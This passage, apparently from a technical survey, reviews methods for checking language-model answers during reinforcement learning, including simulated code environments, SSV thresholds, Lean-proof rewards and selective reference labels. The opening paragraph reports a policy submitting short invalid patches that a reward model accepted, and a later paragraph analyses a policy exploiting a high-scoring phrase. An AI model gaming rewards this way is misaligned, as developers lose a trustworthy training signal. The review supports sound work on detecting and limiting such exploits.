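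A policy can also learn to exploit such errors. When the reward model gave verdicts without written reasoning, the policy began submitting short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted, and its attempts became much shorter after step 20. In a test with 4,000 training examples, adding reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. In mathematics, Huang and colleagues had found judges without written reasoning safer, but those judges only had to compare two answers, while predicting test results requires following what the code does.

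### SWE-World's results

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on stronger models' successful attempts in the simulated environment, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%. Reinforcement learning with simulated output and rewards then raised it to 55.0%. Simulated attempts worked about as well as real ones for fine-tuning. In a controlled comparison, training on 5,700 simulated attempts gave a score of 52.2%, and training on the same number from real containers gave 51.4%.

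The reinforcement learning stage has no such comparison. *SWE-Master* (2026) started from the same model but used real containers, and its score rose from 57.8% after fine-tuning to 61.4% after reinforcement learning, a gain of 3.6 points, close to SWE-World's 3.0. SWE-Master's higher final score may be due more to its fine-tuning data, which was about ten times as large.

Using the simulated tests to choose among eight attempts raised SWE-World's score from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier reward models reached only 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. But SWE-World's selector is given the reference patch and the hidden tests, which would not exist for a new bug. SWE-RM uses only the attempt and its patch, so its selection results better indicate what a programmer could expect.

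### What SWE-World still needs from real execution

The team trained both simulators on data from real containers, about 26,000 examples of command output and 21,000 of test results. They used real tests for all the final scores.

Sun and colleagues present the simulation as a way to avoid the burden of running containers, but they give no figures for its cost. The simulation probably costs more than the sandboxes. A sandbox costs 1.2 cents per rollout, which would buy about two seconds on one B200 chip at Amazon's list price. A rollout can take up to 150 turns, and each command that runs code needs a new prediction from a 32-billion-parameter model. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a later simulator for several kinds of environment, aims to create conditions that real environments rarely produce, such as a disk that fills up during an installation, and states that its purpose is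 "Not for Cost Reduction".

Simulation has a clearer advantage for projects that are hard to build. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects without making a container for each one, while SWE-rebench has 6,500 tasks from 1,429 projects. But a developer cannot run the standard check on a task's tests without a working container, and about 12% of the tasks that Liu and colleagues could run failed that check.

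## Deciding when to pay for the costly check

A score that takes little compute can also be used to decide which responses need the more demanding check. TinyV's cascade has a fixed policy of rechecking only the answers that its rule-based checker rejects. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out when a check is worth the resources it uses and adjusting the policy as responses come in.

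### Two thresholds

Their model has a cheap verifier that gives each response a score *w* between 0 and 1, and a costly verifier whose verdict they treat as correct. The system can accept a response, reject it, or pay for the check and follow the verdict. The aim is to minimise a total cost:

*cost = share of responses checked + L₁ × share of wrong responses accepted + L₂ × share of correct responses rejected*

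The developer chooses the penalties L₁ and L₂. If L₁ is 5, accepting one more in every 100 wrong responses is penalized as much as checking five more in every 100 responses.

Suppose the score is calibrated, so that a response with score *w* is correct with probability *w*. Let a₀ be the share of responses that are wrong and a₁ the share that are correct. The expected cost of each action is then:

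*check: 1*

*accept: L₁ × (1 − w) / a₀*

*reject: L₂ × w / a₁*

The divisions are needed because the penalties apply to shares of the wrong and correct responses, not of all responses. Rejecting costs less than checking when *w* is below a₁/L₂, and accepting costs less than checking when *w* is above 1 − a₀/L₁. With L₁ = 5, L₂ = 2.5 and half the responses correct, the thresholds are 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9.

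| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 4.75 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1 | Check |
| 0.10 | 9.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Reject |

If both penalties were below 1 in this example, checking would never be worthwhile.

A score can be calibrated and still not help the system decide which responses to check. A constant score of 0.5 provides no signal in training, and here it makes the system check every response, at a cost of 1 each. A verifier that gives half the responses 0.05 and the other half 0.95 can be equally well calibrated, but with it the system never runs the check, makes 5% of each kind of error and has an average cost of 0.375. Kiyani and colleagues call the property that distinguishes the second verifier sharpness.

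### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Scores are often badly calibrated in practice, so the Selective Strong Verification (SSV) algorithm doesn't rely on calibration. The developer sets limits on the share of wrong responses accepted and the share of correct responses rejected. SSV starts with two guessed thresholds and adjusts them when a costly check shows whether a response was correct.

The upper threshold moves only when a checked response is wrong. Suppose the limit is 10% and the step size is 0.01. A wrong response that scored between the thresholds lowers the upper one by 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. A wrong response that scored above it raises it by 0.01 × 0.9, divided by the probability that SSV checks a response in that region. If SSV checks one in ten there, the threshold rises by 0.09. The division makes up for the nine in ten it doesn't check. The threshold settles where about 10%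 of wrong responses score above it. The lower threshold works the same way in reverse, using correct responses.

SSV has to check some of the responses it would otherwise accept or reject without checking, because only a check shows whether those decisions are right. If the upper threshold started far too low, SSV would accept almost everything unchecked, get almost no verdicts and never detect the error.

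Kiyani and colleagues prove that each error rate stays below its limit plus an allowance that shrinks as responses accumulate. The proof makes no assumptions about the problems, their order or the quality of the score. But the allowance can be large. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on one response in ten and 95% confidence, their formula gives an allowance of about 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong responses and about 1 point after a million. The proof doesn't limit the number of checks, so a poor score leads to more checks.

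### Mathematics and Sudoku

The SSV experiments used MATH problems at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions one at a time until the system accepted one or ran out of attempts. DeepSeek-Chat supplied the cheap score, and GPT-4o made the costly check by comparing the answer with the reference.

The measured error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3% with both limits at 5%, and between 19.2% and 20.4% with both at 20%. These rates are much closer to the limits than the proof guarantees, but the team chose step sizes and starting thresholds separately for different settings, and a developer would probably need some checked examples to do the same.

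| MATH level | Correct responses | Average score when correct | Average score when wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 82.7% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

SSV doesn't need calibrated scores, which helps on level 2. The scores there rank responses well, but their mean squared error is 0.089, worse than the 0.072 from giving every response a score of 0.922. SSV saved the least on level 5, where the scores separate correct and wrong responses least. Checking every response there solved 63.5% of the problems with 2.8 checks per problem, while SSV solved 60% with 2 checks per problem, a 29% saving.

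The other test used Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid, with a verdict on every move.

| Limit on both errors | Accuracy | Costly checks per puzzle | Checks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move checked | 44.2% | 5.32 | 0% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 46% |
| 3% | 42.7% | 2.14 | 60% |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 77% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 | 87% |
| No move checked | 33.6% | 0 | 100% |

These savings are counted in checks, not money. At the 1% limit, SSV saved 2.45 costly checks per puzzle but called the cheap verifier 5.19 times, so it saves money only if a costly check costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a cheap one. SSV did not save money in this experiment, because the "costly" check was a simple program that looked up the solution and the "cheap" one was a call to a large language model. The results are more relevant when a person has to do the costly check.

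The limits apply to single responses, so errors build up over repeated attempts. If a model cannot solve a problem and gets five independent attempts, a 5% limit gives a 23% chance that the system accepts a wrong answer. The limits are also averages over all responses. SSV uses only the score, so it could accept far more than 5% of wrong answers in geometry and offset this by accepting fewer in algebra.

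### One proof per problem

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote to choose which answer gets the costly check, a formal proof. It trained policies on 7,500 MATH problems without using the reference answers. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the system tries to prove the most common answer correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each training step covers 128 problems, so it takes 128 verdicts to reward 1,024 answers.

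Three 32-billion-parameter models prepare the proof. The first makes up to eight attempts to translate the problem and the answer into a Lean statement. The second looks for a translation that matches the original, and the third makes up to 16 attempts to prove it, stopping at the first success. If an attempt succeeds, rollouts with the proved answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

A wrong answer can still have a valid proof if the translation changes the problem. On the training problems, the whole procedure had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. A model judge without reference answers had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 96.1%.

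The prover can fail on a correct answer, so Chen and colleagues designed a separate reward for groups whose majority answer is not proved. The majority answer gets a slightly negative reward, and the reward for each other answer depends on how many of the remaining rollouts agree with it. This avoids reinforcing an unproved majority, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify tiny rewards. If seven of eight rollouts agree and the proof fails, the formula gives the eighth a reward of 0.0077 and the others −0.0011 each. The advantages are then +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if the eighth had been the only correct response. If the majority was right, training therefore pushes the policy towards a wrong answer.

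The table averages the published scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 27.2% | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Reference answers | 38.7% | 32.0% | 48.4% |
| JURY-RL | 39.1% | 32.8% | 46.9% |
| Model judge | 37.3% | 31.4% | 43.8% |
| Majority answer | 34.9% | 31.4% | 43.1% |

JURY-RL roughly matches training with reference answers for the two smaller models and scores 1.5 points lower for the largest. When four benchmarks in other subjects are included, JURY-RL averages 35.4% and 31.9% for the smaller models, compared with 35.6% and 31.5% for reference answers, and both methods average 43.9% for the largest.

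Small differences here mean little, as one of the team's comparisons shows. They tried rewarding the majority answer even when its proof failed, which gives every rollout the same reward as plain majority voting. Yet over all nine benchmarks, the two runs differed by 4.4 points for the smaller Qwen model and 7.3 for the larger. Majority voting is prone to collapse, which may make its results unusually variable, but two runs with the same reward should not differ this much if a single run is a reliable measure.

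### The time proofs take

A training step with reference answers took about 100 seconds. Proving the majority answers added about 200 seconds when the system had seen none of them before. Having a 72-billion-parameter judge assess them instead added about 80 seconds.

JURY-RL stores every verdict, so it never has to prove the same answer to the same problem twice. Chen and colleagues report that step times approach 100 seconds as the policy's answers settle, but they don't give the total time for a run. Training goes through the problems six times, which allows a rough estimate. If every pass needed new proofs, the run would take three times as long as with reference answers. If only the first pass needed them, it would take a third longer, adding about 3.3 hours to a 9.8-hour run.

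Correct answers usually need few proof attempts, while an answer that cannot be proved uses all 16. Raising the limit to 64 increased the share of MATH-500 answers proved from 87.6% to 91.1% and doubled the time. Harder problems also fail more often at the earlier step of writing the Lean statement. The first model produced a valid statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of 2025 AIME problems.

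Proving an answer in Lean takes far more work than comparing it with a reference answer, which takes almost no time. Proofs therefore make sense for problems without a reference answer, provided a model can translate the problems into Lean.

### Buying some of the reference answers

A developer can also pay people for reference answers to some of the problems and use the majority answer for the rest. Majority answers give surprisingly accurate rewards at first, but the accuracy doesn't last. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because most wrong responses did not match the wrong majority. In another run they describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

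Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, confirmed that wrong majority answers cause the damage. Training on majority answers collapsed, but it stayed stable when they left out the problems with a wrong majority. They then looked for the problems where a reference answer would help most by measuring how much it would change the advantages in a group.

Suppose five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and the other three are correct. The majority reward gives the wrong responses an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29, and a reference answer reverses the signs. The gap between the two sets of advantages, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, is 5.66. If the other three rollouts were wrong too, a reference answer would only set all the advantages to zero, for a gap of 2.83. If the majority is right, the gap is zero and the money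 spent on the check is wasted.

With a limited number of reference answers, choosing the problems with the largest gaps improved the policy most, while random choice and the other selection rules still ended in collapse. Computing the gaps for that comparison required every reference answer in advance, so for practical use the team trained small networks to predict the gaps from the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and the spread of its answers. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority answers that seem most reliable, obtains reference answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and drops the remaining problems.

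With a budget to buy reference answers for 20% of each batch, CARE did consistently better than training on majority answers alone and came much closer to the results of training with every reference answer. The developer could still end up buying answers to more than a fifth of the whole collection if training goes through the problems several times and picks different ones each time.

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) proposes obtaining answers for the problems where the model is most uncertain. It estimates uncertainty from a single rollout per problem, which takes less computation than comparing a whole group of rollouts. However, uncertainty is a rougher guide than the gap, because a model may be uncertain about a problem it gets wrong on every attempt.

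Choosing what to label also helps when training a reward model. In an experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a small reward model selected solutions that it scored highly, most of them wrong, and a larger reward model labelled them. This was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling uniformly sampled solutions.

### Guarantees with few checks

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends SSV to several cheap verifiers. One verifier may suit easy problems and another hard ones, and the mix of problems can change over time. The paper's algorithm, OMVV, keeps separate thresholds for each verifier and picks a verifier at random for each response, favouring those that have cost little and agreed with past checks. It also takes into account how many of the model's other responses to the same problem give the same answer.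 Hajihashemi and Shen prove that both kinds of error are limited, as with SSV, and that over time OMVV's combined cost and accuracy approach those of the best single verifier in the pool. In their experiments, OMVV was more accurate and cost less than SSV with either of two verifiers.

Fewer checks also mean a longer wait for evidence that a system is safe to use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that certifies a model's answers once checks have shown that the risk of error is below a chosen limit. In a test with 2,000 rounds of MATH problems and a 40% limit, the first certificate came after 70 rounds on average when every round was checked, and after 705 when a random 10% were checked. Checking only 10% cut checking time from 1.75 hours to 10.5 minutes with a model judge that takes 3.16 seconds per verdict. The measured risk stayed below the limit, but the system acted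 on only 46.7% of the rounds instead of 92.8%.

### When the policy learns from the decisions

If a system wrongly accepts an answer for a user, the user gets one wrong answer. In training, the same mistake also makes similar responses more likely. The score used in place of the full check can also become less accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. The study compared different models, so it only suggests what might happen as a single policy improves.

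SSV's guarantee still applies in training, because it allows later responses to depend on earlier decisions. As the score became less reliable, SSV would run more checks. It might also discourage the policy from gaming the score. Suppose the policy finds a phrase that always gets a high score, and the limit on wrong acceptances is 5%. While the trick is rare, it could be rewarded every time. Once it made up most of the wrong responses, the upper threshold would rise until the trick succeeded only about 5% of the time. An honest attempt would then get more reward on any problem that the policy solves more often than that. Trusted checks at fixed intervals don't have this effect, and Egashira and colleagues had to use them at every second step to prevent a collapse. Kiyani and colleagues used SSV only to select responses and didn't test its effect on training.

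*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests selective checking during training. The system applies an update if the first verifier's verdict looks reliable, runs a second verifier if the verdict is uncertain, and otherwise skips the update. The table shows results for a 0.8-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K. An update is harmful if it pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

| Method | Accuracy | Updates applied | Harmful share of those applied | Relative cost |
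|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every update | 70.5% | 100% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
| Second check on a random 18% | 70.1% | 41% | 9.4% | 1.16 |
| Second check on a chosen 18% | 74.1% | 41% | 7.0% | 1.16 |
| Second check on all | 73.5% | 74% | 6.7% | 1.38 |

As with a limited budget for reference answers, second checks on 18% of the updates helped when the system chose which updates to check, but not when it picked them at random. Selective checking also matched the accuracy of checking every update and cost less.

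Before training, Hu and colleagues use decisions with known correct verdicts to certify that the harmful share is below 8%. The certificate covers only the policy and verifiers they tested, so they renew it when the policy's rollouts change. Renewing it at every rollout refresh instead of periodically raised accuracy from 74.9% to 75.3% and relative cost from 1.25 to 1.47. When they used a GSM8K certificate for another set of word problems without renewing it, the harmful share was 10.7%.

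A harmful share of 7.0% is only just below the 8% limit, so ruling out luck takes many decisions with known verdicts. By the paper's formula, certifying a rule with the table's error and acceptance rates at 95% confidence would take more than 110,000 such decisions, even if the developer considered no other rule. One reference answer can label many rollouts, so this doesn't require 110,000 problems, but each renewal needs fresh decisions from the current policy.
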